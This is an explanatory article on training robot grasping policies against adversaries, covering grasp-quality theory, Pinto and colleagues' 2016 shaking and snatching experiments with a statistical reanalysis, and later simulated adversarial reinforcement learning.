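# Training robots to grasp firmly by having robots and people try to take the object away

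## Before 2016: what makes a grasp firm, and why lifting the object is a weak test

Adversarial training of robotic grasping teaches robots to hold objects firmly. A robot learns to pick things up while an opponent (a second robot arm, a computer program or a person) tries to shake, push or pull the object out of its grip. Grasps that the opponent breaks count as failures, so the robot learns to choose grasps that are harder to break. *Supervision via Competition* (Pinto, Davidson and Gupta, 2016) did this on a physical robot, using an arm that shakes and snatches. Other researchers have since used simulated forces, awkwardly shaped objects and human volunteers as the opponent.

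A robot's policy is the learned rule that turns what it senses into what it does. The protagonist is the robot or policy learning the task, and the adversary is whoever or whatever tries to make it fail. The training signal is the label, reward or demonstration used to change a policy. Pinto and colleagues described their contest as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

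Their robot had one task, whereas a generalist policy is a single policy that does many, usually by following instructions in words. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a generalist policy that builds on a model of images and text and outputs robot actions. Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs or situations that make a system fail, and engineers now apply it to generalist policies too. The question of what makes a grip hold is much older than this work, and the answer starts with friction.

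### Friction, wrenches and force closure

A gripper touches an object at a few small patches. At each patch the finger presses at right angles to the surface, and friction opposes sliding. Under Coulomb's law, the usual approximation, the friction force along the surface can be at most μ times the pressing force, where μ is the coefficient of friction for the two materials. Pressing harder therefore lets the contact carry more sideways load. The forces a finger can exert without slipping, drawn as arrows from the point of contact, fill a cone called the friction cone. With μ = 0.5, the sides of the cone lean about 27 degrees away from the perpendicular.

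A force whose line misses the object's centre of mass also turns the object. Roboticists call the force and its turning effect (the torque) together a wrench. A wrench on a solid object consists of six numbers, three for the force and three for the torque. A flat shape that can only slide and turn on a table needs only three numbers.

A grasp has force closure when the fingers, pressing within their friction cones, can balance any combination of outside force and torque. Form closure is stricter: the contacts block every movement even without friction. Both are yes-or-no properties. Force closure assumes that the hand can squeeze as tightly as it needs to, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. A weak gripper and a strong one in the same position therefore get the same result. Bicchi and Kumar, in *Robotic Grasping and Contact*, a review from 2000, add that force closure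 does not guarantee stability. Whether an object settles back after a nudge also depends on how the fingers give and how the touching surfaces curve.

Lifting an object is a much easier condition to meet, because the fingers only have to balance gravity, which is one wrench out of all the possible ones. In *Examples of 3D Grasp Quality Computations*, Miller and Allen (1999) simulated a three-fingered robot hand holding a telephone handset. They found a grasp that could have lifted the phone but failed the closure test, because nothing in the hand's position could counter a push from below.

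### A 0.3 kg object in a two-finger grip

Suppose two fingers pinch a 0.3 kg object from opposite sides, each pressing with a force N, and the coefficient of friction μ is 0.5. Friction at each finger can resist a pull along its surface of up to 0.5 × N, so the two fingers together can resist up to 2 × 0.5 × N = N. The object weighs about 2.9 newtons, so pressing with more than that at each finger will lift it if the arm moves gently.

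In the experiments of Pinto and colleagues, the gripper could apply up to 35 newtons, but they reduced this to 7 while the adversary was active. With a 7-newton grip, supporting the object's weight takes 2.9 newtons and leaves 4.1, so a downward tug equal to the weight of a 420-gram tin pulls the object out. With a 35-newton grip, the tug has to exceed 32 newtons, the weight of more than three kilograms.

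That applies when the fingers grip the object at its centre of mass. If they close 5 cm to one side, the weight also exerts a torque of about 0.15 newton-metres around the line joining the two fingertips. Ideal point contacts cannot resist turning about that line. Real fingertips are soft and touch the object over an area, so they can resist twisting up to a limit that grows with the pressing force. For a round contact patch of 1 cm radius under even pressure, the limit for each finger is two thirds of μ × N × radius.

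| | 7 N per finger | 35 N per finger |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pull along the finger surfaces | 7 N | 35 N |
| What remains of that after the weight | 4.1 N | 32.1 N |
| Largest twist the two fingers resist | 0.05 N·m | 0.23 N·m |
| Twist from the weight, 5 cm off centre | 0.15 N·m | 0.15 N·m |
| Does the object leave the table? | Yes | Yes |

With the weaker grip, the object swings until its heavy end hangs below the fingers, but it still lifts off the table. The stronger grip keeps it level, but a downward tug of 1 newton on the heavy side, 10 cm from the fingers, adds another 0.1 newton-metres of torque and starts the object turning. The same grip would have withstood a straight pull about thirty times as strong. The firmness of a grasp therefore depends heavily on where and in which direction somebody pulls.

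### The smallest disturbance that breaks a grasp

To rank grasps, a planner needs one number for each. In 1992 Ferrari and Canny, in *Planning Optimal Grasps*, proposed to take that number from the worst direction. For every direction of wrench w, they compute the best ratio between the size of the wrench that the grasp can resist and the size of the finger forces g that it costs. The quality Q of the grasp is the lowest of these ratios:

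Q = minimum over all directions of w of (maximum over g of |w| / |g|)

All the wrenches that the fingers can produce with a fixed budget of force fill a solid shape when plotted. If the grasp has force closure, the shape surrounds the origin, and Q is the radius of the largest ball centred on the origin that fits inside. Later papers usually call this radius epsilon. Weisz and Allen's *Pose Error Robust Grasping from Contact Wrench Space Metrics* (2012) describes it as the size of the smallest wrench that will break the object free.

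The budget can cap either the force of each finger separately or the sum of the finger forces. The second version relates to the power the motors draw and goes back to a 1990 paper by Kirkpatrick, Mishra and Yap. Which of two grasps is better can depend on the version used.

Ferrari and Canny chose the lowest ratio because one usually can't know in advance which forces and torques will act on a held object. Using it means planning as if an opponent will find the grasp's weakest direction and push there.

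Such an opponent can break the 7-newton pinch with less than a straight pull would need. This calculation treats the pinch as two-dimensional, ignores the object's weight, caps each finger at 7 newtons, and divides torque by half the object's width so that it is also in newtons. A straight pull along the finger surfaces has to reach 7 newtons before the object slips, but the ball's radius is only 7/√3, or about 4. The weakest direction combines a push of 2.3 newtons towards one finger, a pull of 2.3 newtons along the surfaces, and a twist of the same size. The finger that takes the push reaches its 7-newton cap, so the opposite finger can press with no more than 4.7 newtons, and friction there can carry only 2.3. The pull and the twist both load that second finger. None of the three components would have broken the grip alone at this strength.

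The 1992 formula represented the opponent only as a minimum. *Adversarial Game-Theoretic Algorithm for Dexterous Grasp Synthesis* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) made the opponent an explicit second player. It also noted that most of the recent planning methods for many-fingered hands focus on resisting a single wrench, such as gravity.

Forces and torques have different units, so calculating epsilon requires deciding how much torque equals a newton, and Ferrari and Canny admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Epsilon also changes with the point around which one measures torque, as Miller and Allen note. They also compute the volume of the whole shape, which avoids this problem but describes the average case instead of the worst one. In practice, the more serious difficulty is that epsilon is a property of a model, and calculating it requires the shape of the object, the friction coefficient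 and the exact points where the fingers will touch.

### High scores on a real hand

*Human-Guided Grasp Measures Improve Grasp Robustness on Physical Robot* (Balasubramanian, Xu and colleagues, 2010) compared a planner's grasps with grasps that people chose for the same robot hand. Seven volunteers took hold of a robot arm that had a three-fingered hand and positioned it around nine everyday objects, including a wine glass, a soda can, a telephone and a coil of wire. The planner's 49 grasps came from GraspIt!, an open-source simulator that grew out of Miller and Allen's work. The robot then repeated each grasp several times on its own. It closed its fingers, lifted the object and swung it in a circle four times. A try counted as a success only if the object was still in the hand afterwards.

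The people's lifting grasps held in 91% of tries and the planner's in 77%, even though the planner's grasps scored better, with an average epsilon of 0.19 against 0.10. A good part of the gap comes from the coil of wire, which stayed in the hand 95% of the time with the people's grasps and 32% with the planner's. The planner did better on the wine glass and a one-litre bottle.

This does not show that epsilon is worthless, since the researchers had few failed grasps to learn from. They said only that the missing link between epsilon and success deserved more study. They did find that the people, unlike the planner, had lined up the wrist with the object's long axis or at right angles to it. The 14 planner grasps that happened to be within 13 degrees of such an alignment succeeded 93% of the time. A likely reason is that a flat palm then touches more of the object.

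Without the shaking, the people's grasps succeeded 100% of the time, so a lift-only test would have passed all of them. That includes the grasps of the bottle, which the volunteers tended to hold from the top and which fell in three out of five shaken tries. The researchers called the shaking vigorous, but the linear accelerations they list peak at 0.63 metres per second squared, less than a tenth of gravity. They give no lift-only rate for the planner's grasps, so it is unclear how many of those failed because of the shaking.

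Pinto and colleagues cite a later journal article from the same group, *Physical Human Interactive Guidance* (2012), for their claim that analytic measures had proved unstable under shaking. The 2010 numbers support the milder claim that grasps with higher scores fell out more often than grasps with lower ones.

A well-rated grasp can also fail because the robot has slightly misjudged where the object is. Weisz and Allen simulated 480 stored grasps for 96 tools, testing each grasp many times with the object up to 10 mm and 20 degrees out of place. For 72 of the 96 tools, the grasp with the highest epsilon was not the one that most often kept force closure. They then tried both rankings on a real hand with ten objects, using the same random misplacements for each ranking. The grasps with the best epsilon lifted the object in 63 of 93 tries (67%), compared with 85 of 93 (91%) for the grasps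 that had best withstood misplacement in simulation. On the five larger and more complicated objects, the rates were 37% and 81%.

By 2012, researchers had a measure based on the worst disturbance and good evidence that its values did not carry over well to real hands. The errors came from the model, so one response was to do without it and let the robot find out for itself which grasps work.

### Fifty thousand tries and one bit for each

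In self-supervised grasping, a robot learns from its own attempts, and its sensors show whether each one succeeded. The best-known early example is *Supersizing Self-supervision* (Pinto and Gupta, 2015). Most earlier learning systems for grasping relied on people to mark good grasp points in pictures. Pinto and Gupta objected that an object has too many possible grasps for anyone to mark them all, and that people favour places that are meaningful to them, such as the handle of a cup, even where other places would work as well.

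Their robot was a Baxter, a two-armed machine with simple two-fingered grippers, in front of a table strewn with objects. On each try, the software picked out a region of the camera image that seemed to contain an object. The arm moved to 25 cm above it, and the software chose a random point in the region and a random angle for the gripper. The arm went down, closed the gripper and raised it by 20 cm. The reading from a force sensor in the gripper then determined whether the try counted as a success. People only switched the robot on and put the objects on the table. The robot ran for 700 hours and made about 50,000 tries.

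Of some 40,000 random grasp attempts, 8% succeeded. The researchers used these attempts to train a neural network to judge grasps. Its input is a patch of the image, centred on the point where the fingers would close and a little larger than the gripper. Its output is 18 numbers, one for each gripper angle from 0 to 170 degrees in steps of 10, and each number estimates the chance that a grasp at that angle would succeed. Since each attempt tests only one angle, its result is used to train only the output for that angle. To choose a grasp, the robot samples many patches, scores all 18 angles for each and makes the grasp with the highest score. These steps form a complete policy, from camera image to movement.

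The researchers then let the network choose the tries, including tries on new objects, and trained it further on the results. The success rate during this collection rose to 38%. These tries were more useful than random ones because they included hard negatives, which are grasps that the network rated highly but that failed. About 2,000 of them improved the network's accuracy more than 20,000 random tries had. In the final test, the robot picked up 66% of new objects and 73% of familiar ones.

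None of this uses a friction coefficient or shape model, and the data include whatever goes wrong on a real table. But the training signal is a single bit per try, which records whether the object was in the gripper at the top of a 20 cm lift. In the 0.3 kg example, a grip that can supply 3 newtons of friction and one that can supply 35 both get a 1, and so does the off-centre grip that lets the object swing down and dangle. Once the network predicts success for all three, nothing in the training pushes it to prefer one over another.

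The label does partly reflect firmness. A grasp that barely holds will fail on some tries, when the fingers land a few millimetres off or the surface is a little smoother, so over many tries the network should learn to predict a lower chance of success for it. To make some allowance for the arm's imprecision, Pinto and Gupta also had the robot average the scores of neighbouring patches when it chose a grasp in the final test, which favours spots where a small miss does no harm. But this protects only against the robot's own aiming errors. It doesn't protect against a pull or a knock after the lift, because the data included neither.

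One of the failures Pinto and Gupta illustrate is a toy gun that slipped out of the gripper after a grasp they describe, in quotation marks, as "successful". A year later, Pinto and colleagues wrote that the force-sensor label often led to unstable grasps being classed as good ones. More tries would not have fixed this, because the same sensor would have mislabelled the same grasps. The gain from extra data in the 2015 experiments was also already small beyond about 20,000 tries. Labelling grasps correctly required a harder test, one that a grip of 3 newtons would fail.

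## 2016: a second robot arm that shakes and snatches

Pinto and colleagues kept the Baxter robot and the grasping network from 2015 but added a harder test after each successful grasp. In the first stage of training, the adversary shook the arm that held the object. In the second stage, it used the robot's other arm to grab the object and pull. They presented the work in May 2017 at ICRA, a large robotics conference.

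The researchers concluded that a robot learns to grasp better with an adversary, and that a second robot is more useful as an opponent than as another collector of grasps. The evidence for better grasping is fairly good when the robot grips weakly, but thin when it grips strongly. The second conclusion rests on a single comparison, and most of the improvement came from shaking, which needs only one arm.

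### The objective

A round of the game has at most two moves. The protagonist receives a camera image and chooses a grasp. If the grasp fails, the round is over. If the object comes up, the adversary chooses one disturbance, after which the object is either still in the gripper or not. Each player is a neural network, with weights W_p for the protagonist and W_a for the adversary, and the objective is

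minimise over W_p: L_p − α × (minimum over W_a of L_a)

L_p, the protagonist's loss, is 0 if the grasp succeeds and 1 if it fails. L_a, the adversary's loss, is 0 if the adversary gets the object out and 1 if it doesn't. The number α sets how much the adversary's result counts.

The protagonist's loss is 1 for a missed grasp, 0 for a grasp that the adversary breaks, and −α, the best result, for a grasp that holds. A system that only tested whether the robot could lift the object would treat the last two outcomes as equal. Because of the inner minimum, the protagonist trains against the strongest adversary the network can represent, much as Ferrari and Canny rated a grasp by its weakest direction.

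The game counts as zero-sum because the adversary cannot influence L_p, so adding that term to its reward would not change its best move.

Pinto and colleagues trained the adversary and the protagonist in turns instead of solving this formula directly. After the robot collected a batch of tries, they trained the adversary on the results, then trained the protagonist against the updated adversary.

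### Fifteen shakes and thirty-six snatches

The networks for grasping, shaking and snatching share one design, which follows AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Their lower layers start with weights learned from ordinary photographs. The grasping network has the same 18 outputs as in 2015, one for each gripper angle. The shaking network has 15 outputs and the snatching network has 36, and each output estimates the chance that a particular action will dislodge the object.

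The adversary's input is a patch of the image taken before the grasp, centred on the point where the fingers closed and rotated so that they always close along the same line. The patch shows which part of the object the gripper was aimed at. Because the adversary gets no image of the object in the gripper, its input doesn't show whether the object slipped or tilted during the lift.

Each shake combines one of five hand orientations with one of three directions of movement. The hand moves back and forth twice a second with an amplitude of 25 mm. If the motion follows a sine wave, the acceleration peaks at 3.9 metres per second squared, about 40% of gravity and six times the peak that Balasubramanian and colleagues listed in 2010. A vertical shake therefore loads the fingers with up to 1.4 times the object's weight. The 0.3 kg object from the earlier example would need 4.1 newtons of friction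 instead of 2.9. Two fingers pressing with 7 newtons each can supply 7 newtons of friction, so a grip at the centre of mass should hold. A grip 5 cm to one side, which already lets the object swing under its own weight, is much more likely to fail.

To snatch the object, the second gripper pushes against it while closing on it, and then pulls. It can aim at nine points on the object and approach each from four angles, which gives 36 options.

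Pinto and colleagues cut the grip from 35 newtons to 7 during these rounds to favour the adversary. At 35 newtons, the centred grip in the example has 32 newtons of friction in reserve, and the shake uses up only 1.2 of them. Hardly any objects would have come loose, so the adversary would have had almost no successes to learn from, and nearly every lifted object would have received the same label.

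### The label for a successful grasp

In 2015, every grasp that lifted an object got the label 1. The new rule keeps 0 for a failed grasp and changes the label for a successful one:

label = 1 − α × (the adversary's highest predicted chance of breaking the grasp)

If α is 0.5 and the adversary's most promising shake has a predicted 0.8 chance of success, a successful grasp gets a label of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. If that chance is only 0.1, the label is 0.95. The label of a successful grasp can't drop below 0.5 with this α, so lifting an object and then losing it always counts for more than missing it.

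The rule changes which grasp the robot chooses. Training minimises cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities, and the prediction that minimises it is the average of the labels. If a type of grasp lifts the object in a fraction q of tries, and the adversary's best chance of breaking the hold is c, the network's score for that grasp should approach q × (1 − αc). With α = 0.5, a spot where the gripper lifts the object 90% of the time, but a shake has a 0.8 chance of breaking the hold, scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A spot where the gripper lifts it only 70% of the time, but the adversary's chance is 0.1, scores 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67. A network trained only on lift labels picks the first spot, and the adversarially trained one picks the second. A smaller α gives firmness less weight. With α = 0.2, the scores would be 0.76 and 0.69, and both networks would pick the first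 spot.

Training with an adversary could in principle make a robot worse at plain lifting. It could also make the robot better at it, because a single shake can reveal a weak grasp that labels based only on lifting would reveal only over many tries.

The label depends on the adversary's prediction, not on what happened to that object. Using a prediction has the advantage of covering all 15 options, while a real shake tests only one, and a grasp that survives it may still be weak against another. *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which later used people as the adversary, had to rely on the actual outcome.

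Errors in the adversary network carry over into the protagonist's labels. The robot performed about 2,400 shakes, an average of 160 for each option, but only about 700 snatches, or 19 for each of 36 options. Taking the highest of 36 rough estimates also tends to select one that is too high by chance, so some firm grasps probably got labels that were too low.

### Seven hundred objects knocked loose

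The grasping network, or protagonist, first trained on the roughly 40,000 random grasps from 2015, which were labeled only by whether the robot lifted the object. It then chose grasps, and the robot randomly shook whatever it had picked up. Those shakes trained the first version of the adversary, and the adversary's predictions became the labels for training the next version of the protagonist.

After that, both networks chose their own actions. The adversary always used the shake with the highest predicted chance of success. The protagonist chose its grasps at random, favoring better-rated ones, so that it kept trying a variety. Pinto and colleagues attribute the low share of successful grasps during training to this variety. The snatching stage began with the grasping network from the shaking stage.

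| | Shaking | Snatching |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of training | 3 | 2 |
| Grasps tried | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Objects picked up | 2,400 | 700 |
| Objects the adversary dislodged | 500 | 200 |

The adversary won about 21% of the time when it shook the object and 29% when it snatched. Pinto and colleagues give only totals, so we can't tell whether it won less often as training went on. A falling rate would have been the most direct sign that the grasps were getting firmer. Only about 3,100 of the roughly 51,000 tries behind the final network involved the adversary, and it succeeded in 700 of them.

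### How often the robot lifted new objects

The final test used ten objects the robot had not seen before, with ten tries for each. Pinto and colleagues compared the adversarially trained networks with a baseline that had learned from 56,000 grasps without an adversary. They ran the comparison once with the weak 7-newton grip and once with the full grip. For the full-grip test, they also put rubber on the fingers and had the software examine ten times as many patches of each image. The table gives the number of successful lifts out of ten.

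| Object | Weak grip: no adversary | Weak: shaking | Weak: shaking, then snatching | Full grip: no adversary | Full: shaking | Full: shaking, then snatching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis pack | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Hand tool | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Water gun 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Slingy box | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Plush toy | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Turtle toy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
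| Water gun 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Soap bottle | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ring toy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Foam bottle | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All | 47% | 58% | 65% | 68% | 80% | 82% |

A try counted as a success if the robot lifted the object 30 cm off the table. Nobody shook the object or pulled at it, so the results table shows only nominal performance, meaning success on the ordinary task with no adversary, and not resistance to snatching. Lifting with a grip force of 7 newtons still partly tests firmness, because badly placed fingers have little friction to spare, but lifting with 35 newtons tests it much less. The later experiment by Duan and colleagues scored grasps both before and after a disturbance.

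The success rate at the weak grip was 43%, 52% and 58% after successive rounds of shaking, and 55% and 65% after successive rounds of snatching. After the first round, the robot did slightly worse than the baseline, which had been trained on more grasps.

Better equipment helped about as much as the adversary did. Without adversarial training, the stronger grip, the rubber and the extra patches together raised the baseline from 47% to 68%. The ring toy went from no lifts to ten out of ten with every network.

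Snatching added 7 points at the weak grip, but the last round of shaking had added 6, so it is unclear whether snatching helped more than further shaking would have. To find out, Pinto and colleagues would have had to train a copy of the same network on 2,000 more grasps with shakes, or start the snatching from the original network. At full grip, snatching added two lifts in a hundred, both with the turtle toy.

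At full grip, the baseline lifted the hand tool ten times out of ten, but both adversarially trained networks lifted it only six times. The label rule may explain the drop, since it can steer the robot away from a spot that lifts reliably but gives way under a shake. But ten tries is a very small sample. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, puts the uncertainty of a success rate from ten tries at about 30 percentage points either way when the rate is near 50%. The same caution applies to the plush toy, which rose from two lifts to six.

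### Ten objects or a hundred tries

Each percentage in the bottom row comes from 100 tries. If the tries were independent, a gap as large as the 18-point gain over the baseline at the weak grip would occur by chance about 1% of the time, and one as large as the 14-point gain at full grip about 2% of the time.

But the claim is about new objects in general, and the experiment sampled only ten of them. More tries with the same water gun show only how well the robot picks up that water gun. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, also makes the point that the number of objects is what matters for claims about unseen objects. The table also suggests that tries with the same object were not independent. At full grip, the two adversarially trained networks had exactly the same score on nine of the ten objects, which would rarely happen with independent tries. Perhaps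 the researchers set each object down in the same ten positions every time.

A paired t-test starts by subtracting the baseline's score from the final network's score for each object. At the weak grip, in the order of the table, the differences are 0, −1, 4, 2, 1, 1, 5, 4, 0 and 2. Their average is 1.8 lifts out of ten, which is the 18-point gain, and their standard deviation is 1.99. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 0.63, which estimates how much the average would typically vary from one set of ten objects to another. Dividing the average by the standard error gives t = 2.9, above the usual 5% threshold of 2.26 for ten objects. If the adversary made no difference, a t at least this far from zero would occur about 2% of the time.

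At full grip the differences are 4, −4, 3, 0, 4, 2, 5, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 1.4, but they vary more than at the weak grip, so the average is uncertain by 0.86 and t is 1.6. Chance alone would produce an average at least this far from zero about 14% of the time. The t-test assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for ten small whole numbers. Another test avoids that assumption by flipping the signs of the differences in every possible combination. It gives 3% for the weak grip and 19% for the full one.

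The two results don't contradict each other. The 95% range for the true gain runs from about 4 to 32 points at the weak grip, and from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 33 at full grip. Training with an adversary probably helped in both conditions, but ten objects were too few to establish this at full grip. The abstract leads with the less certain full-grip result, 82% against 68%.

Much of the result depends on a few objects. Without the hand tool, t at full grip would be 2.9, well above the threshold, but a poor result is not a valid reason to leave an object out. The two water guns, which are presumably similar, account for 9 of the 18 extra lifts at the weak grip and 8 of the 14 at full grip. The shaking stage alone, compared with the baseline, gives t-values of 2.1 and 1.4, both below the threshold. The table has only one training run for each method, so no test on it can show how much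 repeating the whole training would change the result.

Even if the tries had been independent, 100 per network would have been rather few. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 tries per policy for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The same formula gives roughly 120 tries for 47% against 65%, and 150 for 68% against 82%. Small tests are common in the field. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* quotes a warning from a Toyota Research Institute team that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

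### Opponents or partners

Researchers usually had a second robot do the same job as the first. In 2015, Pinto and Gupta used both of Baxter's arms to collect grasps faster. For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues at Google ran between 6 and 14 arms side by side for two months and collected about 800,000 grasp attempts. Pinto and colleagues asked whether the extra arms could be put to better use.

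Their answer depends on a comparison with the baseline, which represents two arms working as partners. The baseline therefore had 16,000 grasps beyond the original 40,000, against 11,000 for the adversarial training. At the weak grip, the network trained on those 16,000 ordinary grasps succeeded 47% of the time. The network trained with the shaking adversary had reached 52% after two rounds, or about 6,000 grasps.

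The comparison with the baseline is reasonably fair in terms of arm time. If a grasp, a shake and a snatch each take an arm the same amount of time, the shaking stage took 9,000 + 2,400 = 11,400 units on one arm. The snatching stage took 2,700 units but tied up both arms, because one waits while the other works, so it used 5,400. The total is 16,800 units, close to the 16,000 for the baseline's 16,000 grasps.

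An arm shakes an object held in its own gripper, so shaking doesn't require a second arm. Shaking accounts for 11 of the 18 points gained at the weak grip and 12 of the 14 at full grip. A laboratory with one arm could therefore have gained most of the benefit, and a laboratory with two could have had both grasping and shaking objects side by side. The experiment compares a harder test with an easier one. Only the snatching stage pits two arms against each other, and its separate effect is unknown.

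The baseline was also a weak comparison. Extra grasps were already bringing little improvement by the end of the 2015 experiments, so another 16,000 of the same kind were unlikely to add much. The selection method matters too, because grasps chosen by the network had improved it far more in 2015, per grasp, than random ones. The network chose all 11,000 grasps in the adversarial training, but Pinto and colleagues do not say whether it also chose the baseline's extra grasps or the robot made them at random. If many were random, part of the gap is not due to the adversary.

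Other kinds of new data can help without an opponent. A week before the adversarial paper appeared, Pinto and Gupta (2016) reported in *Learning to Push by Grasping* that a network trained on 2,500 grasps and 2,500 pushes of objects across a table was better at predicting which grasps would succeed than one trained on 5,000 grasps. They tested this on recorded attempts, not by having a robot lift objects. Since the pushes helped without opposing a grasp, part of what a shake or a snatch provides may simply be different information about the object, such as where its weight lies.

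Partners did very well with far more data. In the Google experiment, Levine and colleagues' robot emptied a bin of unfamiliar objects, and its failure rate over 30 grasps fell from 47.5% when trained on the first eighth of the data to 17.5% when trained on all of it. The later data came from better versions of the policy, so its quantity was not the only thing that changed. They also used the full data to train a policy like the one from 2015, which looks once and then reaches. It failed on 43 of 100 tries, compared with 20 for a policy that kept correcting its movement from the camera image. The kind of policy that Pinto and colleagues used therefore still failed often, even after training on a very large number of ordinary grasps.

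Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, worked at a larger scale, with seven arms and 580,000 grasps. Their robots were rewarded for lifting an object, with a small penalty for taking long, and faced no adversary. The policy could open and close the gripper at any moment and try again. It lifted unfamiliar objects in 96% of tries, and when somebody pushed an object out of the gripper, the robot recovered and grasped another. The 96% isn't comparable with the 82% of 2016, because the arms, grippers and objects were different. But the result shows that a plain reward for lifting can produce a very capable grasping robot when there are hundreds of thousands of tries and the policy can react to what it sees. Success rose from 87% to 96% as the robots collected the last 28,000 grasps, which the current version of the policy chose. That strengthens the suspicion that self-chosen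 grasps explain some of the adversary's apparent advantage in 2016.

The most useful missing comparison is the same training with random shakes throughout. It would have separated the value of a harder test from the value of an opponent that learns where a grasp is weak. Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, ran a similar comparison on a different kind of policy, a program that a language model writes to control a robot arm. A second language model reads the program and proposes situations for it to practise on in simulation. When the second model acted as an adversary, changing the scene to make the program fail, success on unfamiliar scenes rose by 14.8 points. With random scenes, success fell by 0.3 points. When the adversary had records of the program's runs but not the program itself, the gain was 2.5 points. The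 2016 adversary also had to learn from outcomes alone, though it had thousands of them.

Yoo and colleagues also tried the second model as a collaborator that proposed related tasks slightly beyond what the program could already do. Across four systems for writing such programs, this raised success on other tasks from 11.7% to 62.8%. Across the same systems, the adversary raised success on altered scenes by 14 to 20 points. The two roles served different purposes, so neither was better overall. The collaborator is also quite different from a second arm that collects more of the same grasps, because it chooses the next task to practice.

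Their adversary scored (1 − s₀) × max(0, s₁ − s₀) for each scene, where s₀ is the program's success rate before practising on the scene and s₁ is the rate two rounds later, so the game was not zero-sum. A scene that takes the program from 20% to 90% earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and a scene that stays impossible earns nothing. Under the 2016 rules, an adversary earns as much for breaking a grasp that no robot could have held as for breaking one that a robot could have held.

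## 2017 onward: simulated opponents, and why training against them is hard

The 2016 adversary made only one move, after the robot had lifted the object. A simulated opponent can push at every instant of a task, and thousands of contests cause no wear on real robots. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues built a game of this kind in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which other researchers call RARL. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, using a reward that scores each step. The learners were simulated bodies that balance, run, hop, walk or swim, and none of the tasks involved grasping.

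### A force at every time step

Pinto and colleagues wanted to address the gap between simulation and reality. A policy that learned to walk on simulated carpet may fall over on ice. Nobody can list everything that might differ, so they treated all the differences as extra forces. Higher friction, for instance, acts like an added force at the foot, opposing its motion. A policy that copes with any such force should also cope with the change in friction.

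The contest is a zero-sum Markov game, which runs in steps and in which the next state depends only on the present state and the two players' actions. At each step both players observe the state s, meaning the positions and speeds of the body's parts. The protagonist chooses an action a¹ and the adversary chooses a force a² at the same moment. The simulator works out what happens, the protagonist receives a reward r, and the adversary receives −r. The protagonist's policy μ and the adversary's policy ν aim for

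maximum over μ of (minimum over ν of the expected sum of r(s, a¹, a²) over all steps)

At the solution, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Finding an exact solution is infeasible when forces are continuous, so the two networks train in turns, as in 2016. Each trains over several batches of runs while the other stays frozen.

The adversary applies forces, up to a set limit, at fixed points that the researchers chose using what they knew about each body's weak spots. It can't move the joints. The table gives the average reward of the best policy from each kind of training, measured with no adversary present.

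| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Middle of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| Two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| One-legged hopper | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Two-legged walker | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

The best policies gained 7 or 8% on two tasks and lost about 1% on two others. Averages are more informative than best cases here, because many training runs on such tasks never produce a stable gait. Over 50 runs per task, adversarial training gave a higher mean reward on all four of the harder tasks. The aim was to make the policies robust to changed conditions, and they did keep more of their reward when the researchers changed the body's mass or the friction of the ground.

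The adversary also learned when to push. If the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further and risked running out of track. A push the other way would have been easier to handle, because the cart could slow down.

RARL did less well in a later paper, *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020), which compared it with controllers proven to be stable for disturbances up to a given size. Under adversarial disturbances within that size, the proven controllers stayed stable, while RARL either became unstable or had much larger losses. The adversary that RARL trains against is not guaranteed to find the worst disturbance.

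Both the proofs and the game come from robust control. In H-infinity control, engineers treat nature as an opponent and try to limit the largest ratio of the energy in the system's errors to the energy in the disturbance that caused them. This is close to Ferrari and Canny's measure of a grasp, extended over time. Pinto and colleagues, who credit Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya with bringing the idea into reinforcement learning in 2005, added deep networks for both players.

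### One simulated arm against another

In *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020) applied the continuous game to picking things up again. Two simulated arms face each other across a table. The protagonist has 50 time steps to pick up a block and carry it to a target, and the adversary tries to prevent this. The protagonist is rewarded only for completing the task, which it almost never does early in training, so the researchers relabelled failed attempts as if the block's final position had been the target. For comparison, they trained another arm with the same algorithm while the opposing arm stood still.

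The adversarially trained arm succeeded about 50% of the time against the trained adversary, compared with about 30% for the ordinary arm. When the opposing arm moved at random, the adversarially trained arm succeeded just over 64% of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary arm.

When the block started near the adversary, the adversary reached it first and pushed it off the table. When the block started near the protagonist, the adversary stretched its arm across the protagonist's path. Sometimes it knocked the block off the target after the protagonist had delivered it. These methods had little to do with breaking a grip, so the experiment is better evidence about getting past an obstructive opponent than about holding on firmly.

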